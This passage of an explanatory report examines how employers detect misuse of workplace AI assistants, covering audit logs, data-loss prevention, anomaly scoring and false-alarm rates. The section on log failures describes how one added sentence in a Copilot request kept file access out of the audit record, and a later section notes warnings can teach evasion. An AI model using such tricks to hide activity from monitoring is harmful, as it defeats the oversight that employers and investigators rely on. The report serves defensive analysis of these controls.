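A badly timed collection program can also permanently miss events that are slightly delayed. Suppose it collects Claude events every hour, and an event from 9:59 becomes available only after the 10:00 collection. The next run covers only events from 10:00 onwards, so it never picks up the late one. Anthropic recommends overlapping the time windows by a few minutes and discarding duplicates.

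#### Shared and agent identities

Some records tie an agent's work to a person. When Claude runs a scheduled Cowork task in the cloud, Anthropic's session record marks the run as an agent's and separately names the person who started it. But if the accounting system shows only that the agent's account changed a supplier's bank details, an investigator has to match the time of the change with the assistant's log to find out who requested it. If the agent is busy and serves a whole department, several people's requests may fit.

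Transcripts from Claude's agent for Slack have no default retention period, but they disappear if someone deletes the Slack channel or disconnects the workspace. A dishonest employee with permission to delete the channel could therefore destroy the evidence, unless the company had already exported it.

### When the logs are wrong

Products sometimes fail to record what their vendors promise in the documentation. Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, described the best-known case, a fault in Copilot, in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* (2025). Normally, when a user asked Copilot to summarise a file, the audit record listed that file. When Korman also asked Copilot not to link to the file in its answer, he still got the summary, but the record no longer showed that Copilot had opened the file. An employee could keep this access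 out of the record, deliberately or by accident, by adding one sentence to the request.

Korman reported the fault in July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in August. The fix was on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install, and Korman wrote that Microsoft did not plan to notify them. He also found that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had described the problem a year earlier. Audit records from before the fix may omit files that Copilot opened, and a company using those records in a dispute might not know they could be incomplete.

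Wider logging failures can also leave gaps in this evidence. In 2024, Microsoft told customers that a bug had left some of their security logs, including logs from its sign-in system, incomplete for more than two weeks that September. Google warns that, in rare cases, events may never appear in its reports.

Changes to an export interface can also cause gaps in a company's records. OpenAI removed its older route for exporting conversations on 5 June 2026, three months after releasing a replacement. Its help page lists only one outside supplier, Relativity, that supports the new conversation logs, though Elastic's documentation also describes support for them. A company that relied on another supplier's tool could have stopped receiving conversations while its other ChatGPT records kept arriving.

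A missing log entry is therefore weak evidence that an employee did not open a file. When two systems log the same event, as Google's Gemini and Drive often do, comparing their logs may reveal a missing entry. The comparison needs only metadata, so a company could run it routinely without reading anyone's prompts.

### What the AI provider sees

AI providers also monitor their services, mainly for breaches of their own usage policies. At Anthropic, automated safety systems process customers' prompts, and staff may view content for a safety investigation. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a log that shows eligible customers when Anthropic staff have viewed their content. Entries arrive within two business days and give the reason and the team, but not the individual.

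This log covers Claude Code sessions that use an API key. An employer can learn from it that someone at Anthropic viewed a prompt, but cannot retrieve the prompt through the compliance interface. Employers can read conversations from Claude Enterprise accounts, but they get no log of whether Anthropic's staff have read them.

In its privacy guide for Gemini, Google promises that nobody will review Workspace customers' content without permission. OpenAI may keep temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety purposes. It also reserves the right to enforce its policies across work and personal accounts connected through ChatGPT's account switcher. This may let OpenAI link two accounts that an employer could not, which matters if an employee splits a plan for misuse between them.

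But a provider knows little about any particular workplace. Asking which meeting rooms external partners use, or for a list of contracts due for renewal, breaks no ordinary usage policy. OpenAI or Microsoft would have no reason to know that the sales representative asking has no meeting this week, or that she handed in her notice on Monday. Her employer could find both facts in its own records.

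## How much can data-loss prevention catch?

Data-loss prevention (DLP) is software that recognises sensitive data and issues a warning, blocks the transfer or logs it when that data is about to go somewhere it should not. Companies used it to check email and USB sticks long before they had AI assistants, and vendors have since extended it to prompts. DLP does not take into account why an employee wants the data, so it needs no profile of anyone's behaviour, but it also cannot distinguish a thief from an honest colleague who sends the same file.

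### How DLP recognises data

The simplest method combines a pattern with a checksum. The last digit of a payment card number is a check digit, which lets software reject most mistyped or unrelated numbers with a calculation called the Luhn test. For example, 4485 3647 3952 7352, a sample number in Microsoft's documentation, fits the pattern because it has 16 digits and begins with a 4, as Visa numbers do. The software then doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9.

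| Digit | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After this step | 8 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The bottom row adds up to 80. A valid number gives a multiple of 10, so this one passes. If the last digit were 3, the total would be 81 and the number would fail.

About one random number in ten also passes, so the software checks the surrounding text. Under the rule in Microsoft's *Credit card number*, a number that passes both tests counts as a low-confidence match. A keyword or an expiry date within 300 characters raises it to high confidence. The keywords include "card number" and "Visa", but also "reference number" and "transaction", so an invoice reference that passed both tests could count as a high-confidence match. The rule would miss a card number spelled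 out in words. Patterns also can't detect information without a fixed format, such as a plan to buy a competitor.

Exact matching compares text with the company's own records, such as a table of customers' account numbers. Microsoft says this produces fewer false positives than general patterns, since an invoice reference would match only if it were also in the table. But it works only for structured data, and it would miss the account numbers of customers who joined after the table was last updated.

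Document fingerprinting applies a similar idea to prose. The software splits a confidential document into short, overlapping runs of words, converts each run into a code called a hash, and stores the hashes. It then does the same with an outgoing document and counts the matches. Suppose the confidential document contains the sentence "The merger closes on 4 March if regulators approve." Runs of three words give seven hashes. Changing "closes" to "completes" changes three of them and leaves four that match. Rewriting the sentence as "Expect the deal in early March, subject to clearance" leaves no matches.

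In *Content-based data leakage detection using extended fingerprinting*, Shapira, Shapira and Shabtai (2013) tried to make fingerprints withstand rewording. They also hashed runs that skip words, and they alphabetized the words in each run, so a synonym or a reordered sentence destroys fewer matches. They left out runs common in non-confidential documents so that a shared email signature would not raise an alarm. Microsoft's version of fingerprinting is for standard forms, such as a patent template. Administrators can set how much of the text must match, from 30% to 90%, or require an exact match, though Microsoft warns that even a change to a footer can prevent an exact match.

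A trained classifier learns from examples what confidential documents are like, so it can recognise one that nobody has registered. According to Shapira and colleagues, classifiers need many training documents and produce many false alarms. They also miss a confidential paragraph inside a long, otherwise harmless document, because the rest of the text outweighs it.

Software that relies on sensitivity labels doesn't have to recognise a file's content. An employee or an automatic rule labels the file, for example as Highly Confidential, and other programs act on the label. This fails if the file has no label or if nobody has configured the other programs to act on it. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, tells administrators to check which usage rights a label grants and whether any DLP rule for Copilot refers to it, because the label's name doesn't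 show either. Microsoft also plans a control that would keep unlabelled sensitive files out of answers from its Cowork tool, and Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives an estimated date of January 2027.

### Where the check takes place

The amount of innocent content a detector must inspect depends on where it runs.

| Place | What the software can inspect | Innocent content it must inspect | Main gap |
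|---|---|---|---|
| Work device | Files and text that an employee opens, copies or uploads | The most, including private use of the computer | Personal phones |
| Browser | Text typed or pasted into websites, including personal AI accounts | A lot, unless the employer excludes private sites | Other programs on the computer |
| Assistant's input | Prompts | Every prompt | Data the assistant fetches itself |
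| Retrieval | Files and emails the assistant is about to use | Very little, if the software reads only labels | Unlabelled files |
| Assistant's output | Finished answers | Every answer | Reworded data |
| Exit from the company | Emails, uploads and copies to USB sticks | Everything employees send out | Photographs of a screen |

Checking files when the AI tool retrieves them is the least intrusive method, because the software can compare a file's label with a rule without reading the prompt. For theft, checking data as it leaves the company matters more, because asking an approved assistant about a contract doesn't move any data outside the company.

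Copilot's DLP checks cover only some of these places. If an employee types a card number into a prompt, Copilot can either refuse to answer or answer without searching the web. This check scans only typed text, not files uploaded with the prompt. When Copilot retrieves files, it can leave out the content of those with chosen labels, but it may still cite them, and a title alone could reveal an acquisition. The label rule doesn't cover calendar invitations or emails from before 2025. None of these checks scans the finished answer.

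Microsoft has been closing other gaps. It announced in *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) that, from mid-April, the label rule would apply to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever a company stores them. A separate label setting now blocks every feature in those three programs that analyses a file's content, according to Windows Forum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026).

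A company can also check prompts at its own gateway before they reach an outside AI provider. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes PayPal's gateway, which serves more than 12,000 developers. For uses that involve sensitive data, the gateway can block a prompt, mask the data or replace each value with a realistic substitute. Masking can spoil the task, since a model can't apply an age limit to a hidden date of birth. With substitutes, the model can still do the task, and the gateway puts the real values back into the answer. Sasidharan and colleagues write that this "reduces exposure rather than guaranteeing" that no sensitive value leaves. Substitution protects customers' data from the AI provider but not from a dishonest employee, who sees the real values in the answer.

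#### Discarding the text or keeping it

DLP software can scan a prompt, act on any match and immediately discard the text. The employer then has no archive for a curious manager to browse or an intruder to steal. The employer can instead store prompts and answers for review, and Microsoft's compliance tools can display both. With stored text, an investigator can check whether an alert was a mistake, and the company can search old prompts once it knows what someone took.

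As a compromise, a company can store only the alerts, each with the rule that matched and a few words of context. Employees could then challenge mistaken alerts, and the DLP system would keep no copy of prompts that matched no rule. The company can also let administrators write rules without letting them read people's text. Microsoft has an administrator role that can edit Copilot's DLP rules but cannot read prompts or answers.

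Companies should also check what their software does by default. Microsoft's ready-made rule for Copilot prompts starts in simulation mode, which logs matches without blocking anything. This helps employers find false alarms before they interrupt anyone's work. But an employer that never changes the setting is monitoring prompts without preventing any disclosure.

### Measured error rates

There appears to be no independent published test of how well a commercial DLP product performs on employees' real prompts to a work assistant. The nearest evidence comes from tests of software that detects personal data. These tests mostly used invented text, and companies that sell related products ran several of them.

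Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, compared a detector they built at the technology company Cisco with three others. They set each detector to wrongly flag no more than 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations for any one kind of data. They then measured how much each one found in separate collections of synthetic text. In one collection, Cisco's detector found 98% of the examples containing card numbers, while detectors from NVIDIA and Fastino found 69% and 57%. For tax numbers, the figures were 85%, 64% and 40%.

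Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% can produce many false alarms. A company whose 5,000 employees each send 20 prompts a day has 100,000 prompts to check. If the same rate applied to single prompts, the software could wrongly flag up to 100 a day for each kind of data. Cisco's detector covers 12 kinds, so the total could reach 1,200 a day.

The detection rates also depend heavily on what counts as a correct answer. Hsu and Berlin's software found 92% of the examples with social security numbers when judged by labels they created, but the same output scored 24% by the collection's original labels. The original labels often marked codes that nothing in the text identified. One treated "YV9022888" as a passport number in a sentence that didn't mention passports. Hsu and Berlin's labels are arguably more sensible, but the researchers also trained their software on labels of the same kind.

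Older, rule-based detection does much worse on incomplete data. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. Presidio, a widely used open-source tool that relies largely on patterns, found 23% of the details that appeared in full and 2% of those that appeared in part, such as a name reduced to an initial or the last four digits of an identity number. Two large language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 78% and 84% of the partial details. Presidio was at a disadvantage because the test covered 51 kinds of data, including religion and criminal record, which have no standard format.

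Ordinary numbers also cause false alarms. *SurrogateShield* (2026) ran Presidio on 1,124 queries with a rule that matches every date, so only 51% of the dates flagged as birth dates were correct. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), Presidio's precision on tutoring conversations was only 25% because it mistook mathematics for identifiers. Prompts about budgets or stock levels could cause similar false alarms.

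Desai, Tang and colleagues ran the test closest to an employer's problem in *SafeGPT* (2026), using invented prompts about healthcare, finance and company secrets. Pattern rules caught 68% of the unsafe prompts but also flagged half of the safe ones. The team's own system, which also compares prompts with a map of the company's internal knowledge, caught the same share and flagged 79% of the safe prompts. The paper's headline figures of 92% precision and 87% recall (the share of unsafe prompts caught) don't match its tables, and the results imply a test set of only about 50 prompts. These numbers are too rough to predict how a product would perform at work, though they suggest that company secrets are much harder to recognise than card numbers. None of the tests measured whether the person sending the data meant harm.

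### Summaries, translations and inherited labels

AI assistants weaken matching because people often use them to reword text. If the sales representative asks for a summary of 40 contracts, the answer may contain every customer's price and renewal date but no sentence from the originals. Exact matching might still find an account number. A fingerprint would probably fail, and a German translation would leave it little to match except names and figures. A trained classifier has a better chance because it learns the topic as well as the wording, but it would also flag many harmless documents about contracts.

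One possible remedy is a document signature that survives rewording. In preliminary tests, *SemTrace* (2026) embedded a code in the meaning of protected text, using material from two machine-learning conferences. Its detector recovered about 11 parts of the code from protected reviews and between one and two from unprotected ones. After automatic paraphrasing, it still recovered between 9 and 11. A company would have to mark its documents before anyone misused them, and these results don't show whether the signature would survive in a three-line summary.

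Vendors have a simpler answer: copy the source's label onto whatever the assistant creates. According to *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026), files generated by Microsoft 365 Copilot have inherited the highest label in their source material since a release on 1 July 2026. Kusenberg, an IT consultant, asked Copilot to turn a conversation about a fictional acquisition into a Word report. The report was labelled Highly Confidential, although he never opened the label menu.

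The new file inherits its label from its sources, regardless of its content. This works well for paraphrases, since rewording a secret doesn't lower its label. But one harmless sentence from a confidential presentation could give a whole report the highest label, and employees who see too many such labels may start to ignore or remove them. If the sources are unlabelled, the new file has no label to inherit. The label also applies only to the file, not to text that someone retypes elsewhere or photographs on a screen.

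### When labels failed

On 21 January 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was summarising emails marked confidential, despite DLP rules that should have prevented it. In an advisory of 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot use labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). The problem did not appear to affect other folders, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that sent messages may also contain the emails they answer.

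Microsoft began releasing a fix in early February. By mid-month it had not finished or said how many organisations the fault affected, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*. Britain's National Health Service was among those that noticed the problem.

Copilot works with the permissions of the person asking, so the fault probably did not open one employee's private mailbox to another. But it did remove a control on authorized users, because data-loss prevention rules are meant to keep Copilot from using material that person may already open. The customers had applied the labels and set up the rules correctly, so reviewing their settings would not have revealed the fault. A company could have found it by putting a harmless test email with a confidential label in each folder and regularly asking Copilot to summarise each one.

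### Careless employees, thieves and fraudsters

DLP works best when the company knows what the sensitive data looks like and the employee isn't trying to disclose it. Desai and colleagues give the example of a software engineer who pastes an error message into an assistant without noticing that it contains a live password for another system. The software blocks the prompt and explains why, and the engineer replaces the password with a placeholder and gets help with the error. No colleague has to read the conversation, and the software doesn't need to keep it.

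A thief could learn from the same warning which wording to avoid next time. The warning can still produce useful evidence, because someone who overrides a clear warning can't easily claim later that it was an accident. Microsoft lets companies allow employees to override a warning if they give a business reason. If the sales representative wrote that she needed the contracts for Thursday's meeting, an investigator could check her calendar without reading her other prompts.

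Fraud may not trigger any warning. An accounts clerk who asks an assistant to draft a false supplier invoice may use only a supplier's name, a purchase order number and an amount, which honest clerks put into prompts every day. Alfozan's alleged questions to OpenAI's internal agent about meeting rooms would probably not have triggered a warning either. A rule that blocked them would also have blocked anyone booking a room for a client.

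## Can anomaly detection find a misuser without burying investigators in false alarms?

Anomaly detection scores activity by how far it departs from a person's or group's usual pattern. It does not need to recognise sensitive data, so it could flag an accounts clerk who suddenly asks the assistant about suppliers she has never dealt with, even if her prompts would trigger no data-loss prevention rule. But honest people's work changes too, and they far outnumber misusers. In a field test at Google, a detector found three or four of 15 simulated thieves when analysts investigated ten people a day.

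### How behavioural scoring works

A company first chooses features, the measurable facts that the software will compare. For an AI assistant, these might include how many files it opens for each employee, when the employee uses it, how many prompts the employee sends, and how far the topics are from the employee's job. Metadata is enough to measure all of these except the topics. Judging a topic normally requires processing the prompts, although the department that owns the opened files gives a rough idea.

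The software then works out what is normal. Suppose the assistant usually opens 12 files a day for the sales representative, with a standard deviation (the typical spread) of 4. On the day she asks about contract renewals, it opens 40. A common score is the day's count minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. Hers is (40 − 12) / 4 = 7, an extreme departure from her own baseline. If other sales representatives average 30 files a day during renewal season, with a standard deviation of 10, her score against her peers is only 1, which suggests that the season explains the jump.

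Counts like these miss a thief who takes one valuable document. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Google has used since 2018 to score individual accesses. One neural network converts facts about the employee into a list of numbers. The facts include job type and length of service, but mainly concern the people she meets, reviews code with or shares a manager with. Another network does the same for the document, using only who has opened it before. The system treats an access as more suspicious the further apart the two lists are. It doesn't use the document's text or the time of day.

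Google needed no examples of theft to train it. The engineers treated past accesses as normal and made artificial anomalies by pairing one employee's access with another employee's details. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a model trained this way ranks accesses by a quantity called lift:

lift = P(access | employee's situation) / P(access)

Lift is the probability of the access for someone in that employee's situation divided by its probability across the company. Suppose one in 1,000 accesses across the company is to a payroll file. If half of a payroll clerk's accesses are to such files, the lift is 0.5 / 0.001 = 500. If one in 100,000 of an engineer's accesses is to a payroll file, the lift is 0.01, so an engineer who opens one gets a high anomaly score. Because lift is relative to the company-wide probability, a document isn't suspicious just because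 few people open it.

Investigators need one case per person rather than thousands of separate scores. Facade groups each person's similar accesses and adds up only the highest score from each group, because adding up every score would penalise people who simply do a lot of work. Opening forty similar sales contracts would count as roughly one odd access, while opening a contract, a chip design and a payroll table might count as three. Facade also drops an access if several people with similar colleagues opened similar material at about the same time, since they are probably working on the same project.

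### Microsoft's "Risky AI usage" policy

Microsoft Purview includes a ready-made scoring policy called "Risky AI usage", which looks for visits to generative AI websites and for sensitive information in prompts and answers from Copilot and agents. According to Microsoft's announcement, *Insider Risk Management empowering risky AI usage visibility and security investigations* (Borges, 2024), the policy also looks for answers drawn from sensitive files and covers ChatGPT Enterprise. A company has to install a browser extension on employees' devices. The company can also add resignation dates from its personnel system and alerts from software that checks messages for inappropriate content.

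The results help determine each user's risk level, which can trigger controls automatically. According to Borges, a company could block high-risk users from Copilot or from confidential document sites. An innocent employee could then lose a tool she needs before anyone has investigated.

Most of these signals concern sensitive content rather than unusual behaviour, so the policy will probably raise many of the same false alarms as data-loss prevention. The sales representative's contract summary could raise her score whatever her reason for requesting it. A resignation date would make theft a more likely explanation, but most people who resign steal nothing. Borges gives no detection rate or false-positive rate for the policy.

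### The base-rate calculation

Suppose five of a company's 10,000 employees misuse the assistant in a given month, and the company's detector catches 80% of misusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags four misusers and about 100 innocent people, so its precision is 4 / 104, or about 4%. The detector classifies about 99% of employees correctly, but accuracy is misleading when misuse is this rare, because a detector that never flagged anybody would classify 99.95% correctly.

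The general formula is:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

With so few misusers, improving recall (the share of them caught) barely raises precision. Even catching all five would bring it only to about 5%. Reducing false alarms raises it much more.

| Detector | Misusers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
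| 80% recall, 1% false positives | 4 | About 100 | About 4% |
| 80% recall, 0.1% false positives | 4 | About 10 | About 29% |
| 80% recall, 1% false positives, then a second check | 3.6 on average | About 5 | About 42% |

The second check in the last row passes 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones. It might look for files sent to a private email address. Two mediocre tests together can do better than one very good test, though they miss a few more misusers.

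That calculation assumes the checks are independent, meaning that an innocent person flagged by the first is no more likely than any other innocent person to be flagged by the second. Real checks are rarely independent. A company lawyer working on an acquisition may open unfamiliar files, work late and send documents to outside advisers, which could set off three alarms for the same innocent reason. If the second check flagged half of the innocent people flagged by the first, instead of 5%, precision would be about 7% rather than 42%.

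A better second check uses information outside the activity log, such as whether the lawyer's department is working on an acquisition. Her manager would know, but asking would reveal that she is under suspicion, which may damage trust even if the answer clears her.

A company can also raise the base rate by scoring only a higher-risk group. Suppose 200 employees are about to leave and two of the five misusers are among them. The original detector, applied only to those 200, would flag 1.6 misusers on average and about two innocent people, a precision of about 45%. The other 9,800 employees would not be scored, but the detector would miss the three misusers who are staying. Fraudsters in particular often need to keep their jobs.

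False alarms also add up over time. If the 1% error rate affected people at random each month, about 1,100 innocent employees would come under suspicion at least once in a year. In practice, the same people are likely to be flagged repeatedly, because their work stays unusual.

A published false-positive rate means little without its unit, which may be a person, a day's activity or a single event. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that a rate of 0.1% per event produces 10,000 false alerts a day at a company that logs 10 million events a day.

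### The CERT datasets

Companies rarely publish records of what their employees do, so most researchers test detectors on simulated records. The standard dataset, from the CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, contains invented logins, emails, web visits, file use and USB connections, along with scripted attacks. According to the survey *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020), the dataset also includes a personality score for each simulated employee, and its release r6.2 contains five attack scenarios.

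Insiders are much more common in these datasets than one would expect in a real company. The widely used release r4.2 has 70 insiders among 1,000 users over 500 days, according to *Anomaly Detection for Scenario-based Insider Activities using CGAN Augmented Data* (2021). That is 7%, or 140 times the share in the example above.

The ordinary employees in CERT are also too predictable. CERT's creators generated the employees' activity by random sampling, and Kantchelian and colleagues argue that real employees' behavior is far more varied, so tests on CERT may understate false alarms. In *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), five security experts rated the realism of log entries from 1 to 5, giving CERT an average of 1.78 and logs from a competition among real students an average of 4.25. CERT's emails are mostly meaningless combinations of words.

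The scripted attacks can be obvious. In one case from a paper on a detector called DMFI, an employee logs on at 1:34 a.m., later connects a USB device and visits WikiLeaks, where the recorded page text is "spy bait bait distort evade". Flagging this session is little evidence that a detector could recognise a false invoice.

CERT's labels have problems too. Angdembay (2026) had to correct the released calendars of incident days before using them in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* Even a correct label covers a whole day, most of which the insider may have spent on normal work. The data also predates AI assistants, so it contains no prompts, answers or agent activity.

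### Detectors that use language models

Many recent detectors give logs to a language model, which can interpret an email or a web address as well as count them. They differ in how they use the model:

- Kong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DMFI*, trained one model on the text of emails and web pages and another on short summaries of each day's actions. A small network combines their scores.
- Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RedChronos*, let several models vote, giving more weight to those that did well in earlier tests. Another model repeatedly rewrites the instructions to correct past mistakes.
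- Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026), in *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, had one model turn every ten events into 17 risk scores, such as "after-hours activity". A second model classified the sequence of scores.
- Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025), in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, simply asked two models to label each line of a log.

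| Test | Data | Malicious share | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | CERT r4.2 | About 20% | 93% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Li and colleagues | CERT r4.2 | About 24%* | 99% | 2.2% | 93% |
| Alghamdi and colleagues | CERT r5.2 | 46% | 94% | About 86%* | 49% |
| Gelman and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 385 synthetic log lines | 1% | 100% | 10% | 9% |
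| Gelman and colleagues, GPT-4o | 385 synthetic log lines | 1% | 100% | 45% | 2% |

*Calculated from the other published figures.

The high precision in the first two rows depends heavily on the test data. Both teams left out most of the innocent activity, a common way of handling the imbalance in CERT. Suppose Kong and colleagues' detector had the same error rates at the company with 10,000 employees. Over 20 working days, it would score 200,000 daily sessions. If each of the five misusers did something wrong on two days, ten of those sessions would be malicious. The detector would catch about nine and flag about 1,800 innocent ones, so its precision would fall from 95% to about 0.5%.

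Alghamdi and colleagues' result is weaker than it looks. Since 46% of their test samples were malicious, a program that flagged everything would have had a precision of 46%, only slightly below the 49% they achieved. The innocent samples all came from the 99 insiders' own records, so the test did not measure false alarms among the dataset's other 1,901 users. Alghamdi and colleagues make no claim about the false-positive rate in real use.

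Gelman and colleagues used a more realistic share of malicious cases, but they had only four. Claude Sonnet 3.7 helped generate the logs it later classified, which may have made the task easier. Both models are now old, and results depend heavily on the model used. When Li and colleagues gave six models the same instructions, the false-positive rate on r4.2 ranged from 2% to 64%.

A more recent test, *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026), included stronger models. It simulated 51 days at a company with three problem employees and gave the records to ten models. Before any misconduct began, eight of the models each flagged about 2% of innocent employees, one flagged 6% and one flagged 81%.

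The simulation included a malicious employee, Jax, who phoned a colleague, Chris, and then used Chris's account. All ten models connected the call with the suspicious login 17 minutes later, but eight still treated Chris as a suspect. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2, cleared him because the login came from an unfamiliar computer on a home network while he was working normally on his own devices. An investigator who saw only the unusual activity on Chris's account could easily have accused him.

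Even the best of these false-positive rates is too imprecise to plan with. Flynt's simulation measured false alarms on only 48 innocent employees, so flagging one of them gives a rate of 2%. A company with 10,000 employees needs to know whether the rate is 1%, 0.1% or lower, and a test this small can't show that.

#### From one company to another

Yu and colleagues tested whether detectors still work when moved to a different company. They used AI agents to simulate a technology company, a financial firm and a medical institution, each with 20 employees. Four detectors had precision between 88% and 96% when trained and tested on CERT. On the simulated companies, three of the four flagged everything, so their precision fell to 30%, the share of malicious cases in the test. The fourth reached about 35%.

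The new companies were also simulations, so these figures don't predict what would happen at a real employer. They do show that a detector can learn the quirks of one dataset instead of general signs of misuse. CERT's insiders work at odd hours and copy files to USB sticks because they are scripted to. Working at three in the morning is normal at a hospital, and someone misusing an AI assistant may never use a USB stick.

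### The test at Google

Google's Facade is the clearest example of a detector tested against the real activity of a large workforce. Google has more than 100,000 full-time employees, and Facade scores about 10 billion events a year after removing repetition. For two weeks, fifteen employees volunteered to act as thieves and look for confidential information outside their normal work, such as plans for a new device or unpublished AI research. They used their own accounts, chose their own methods and took nothing out of the company. Google then checked whether Facade could find them among everyone else.

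Each day, the system ranked employees by their activity over the previous week. Kantchelian and colleagues calculated that if analysts had investigated the ten highest-ranked people, skipping anyone investigated in the past seven days, they would have found three or four of the 15 volunteers. Simpler ways of combining the scores, such as adding them, needed far more investigations to find as many.

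Whether this is a good result depends on what the company expects. Ten investigations a day is manageable for Google, and on any given day more than 99.99% of its employees would not be investigated. But 11 or 12 of the volunteers would have gone undetected. If analysts investigated ten people every day for two weeks, they would investigate 140 people to find those three or four, and presumably almost all the others would be innocent. The calculation also assumes that analysts always recognise a thief when they investigate one.

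Scoring single events would take more work. The most suspicious act by any volunteer ranked within the top 0.0003% of events, but at Google's scale, analysts would still have to examine about 80 events a day to reach it.

Kantchelian and colleagues also report that Facade found several serious, previously unknown incidents in its first weeks of use. They don't say how many incidents it found or how many false alarms it raised in that time.

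The test's best feature for privacy is that Facade needs little data. It uses records of who opened what, excludes private meetings and personal accounts, and does not analyze the contents of documents. An employer could monitor the files an assistant opens in the same way, without reading any prompts, if its logs link each file to the employee who made the request. But this approach would miss misuse that leaves no trace in file access, such as using the assistant to fake a receipt.

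Li and colleagues also tried their system in a real workplace, the security centre of the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. They report that it cut the number of logs staff had to review by about 90%. They don't report whether the logs that staff no longer read contained any real threats, so this figure doesn't show how well the system detects them.

### Changing habits and patient misusers

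AI assistants can change a whole company's behaviour within days. If an employer introduces an agent that opens 200 files every Monday to prepare a report, everyone who uses it will suddenly depart from their own baseline. Comparing users with their peers helps once most of the team has adopted the agent, but the first few users will look suspicious. A detector can also react to a change in what the logs record, such as Google's addition of an entry for each file Gemini reads.

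Some evidence suggests that a well-designed baseline can last. Facade performed about as well on its highest-ranked cases when its training data was a year old, despite the transfers and new projects at Google in the meantime. This is probably because Google updates the facts about each employee's colleagues daily, even when it doesn't retrain the model. The test did not examine a sudden change in how people use AI. Facade's method also doesn't apply to agents with their own accounts, since they have no meetings or managers from which to judge what is normal.

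Frequent retraining would keep up with new habits, but it would also let misuse become part of the baseline. Kantchelian and colleagues tested this by adding the volunteers' attacks to the training data as if they were normal activity. The model could still pick out some attacks when analysts reviewed one event in 100,000 and the training data held up to four copies of each attack, but it did worse than chance with 256 copies.

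A patient misuser may not need to influence the baseline. If the sales representative asks the assistant for two contracts a day, she will have all 40 after a month of unremarkable activity. The Facade paper acknowledges that the system cannot detect misuse that looks like an employee's everyday work, and Google relies on other defences for that. The volunteers were told to look outside their normal work, so the test left out the kind of theft that the system is least able to find. A monitor that connects requests over several weeks might detect the accumulation, but it would still need a way to distinguish theft from a sales representative's legitimate reading of sales contracts.

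Behavioural scoring is therefore more useful against some misusers than others. A detector might well have flagged the Rippling manager's constant searches for Deel's name. Alfozan's alleged questions about meeting rooms would probably have stood out only if his job never involved meetings.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

A low average false-positive rate can hide a high rate for a small group. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 employees work nights, and the detector wrongly flags 20% of them but only 0.6% of everyone else. The company-wide rate is about 1%, but night workers, who make up 2% of the workforce, account for about 40 of the 100 false alarms.

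Unusual jobs cause a similar problem. A company's only translator may open files from every department, and there are no other translators to compare her with. Internal auditors and security testers are supposed to look at things other people don't. Ranking by lift should in theory avoid penalising people merely for having a rare job, because it compares their access with what is usual for someone in their situation. But a model has few examples of a rare job to learn from.

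Angdembay found direct evidence that an anomaly score can depend on who someone is as well as what they did. The detectors in that audit were language models trained on the CERT logs of innocent users, and they gave a day a high score if they predicted its text poorly. Each day's text began with a profile of the user, containing organisational details and simulated personality scores. When Angdembay replaced the profile with another user's and left the activity unchanged, the model predicted that activity less accurately.

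Basing the score only on activity, and not on the profile, made it better at picking out an insider's incident days. An incident day scored higher than one of the same person's normal days about 68% of the time with the profile included and 85% of the time without it. The usual evaluation mostly compares different people's days, so it gives little weight to whether a detector can distinguish a person's misconduct from their normal work. Removing the profile from the score did not solve the whole problem, because the model still used the profile to predict the activity.

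Disabled employees may face more false alarms. Someone with dyslexia may ask the assistant to summarise far more documents than colleagues. A person with chronic pain may work in short bursts, or late in the evening after a bad day. If the person's condition varies, even comparing them with their own past behaviour may not help. Carers and part-time workers can have equally irregular hours. Facade leaves out the time of day, which removes one source of these errors but also discards a clue that might occasionally help.

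The choice of whom to score can add to the imbalance. Some of Microsoft's other policy templates start scoring people after a poor performance review or a demotion. These people may have more reason to harm the company, but they may also be in a dispute with a manager who treated them unfairly. An employee whose disability affected her performance review could come under closer scrutiny.

None of the evaluations described here reports false-positive rates by working hours, type of job or disability. Kantchelian and colleagues say that Google checks whether certain categories of employees appear too often in the final results, but they don't name the categories or give figures. An employer can compare false alarms across shifts and departments using records it already has. Disability is harder to check because many employees never tell their employer they have one, and asking them in order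 to test a surveillance system would itself be intrusive.

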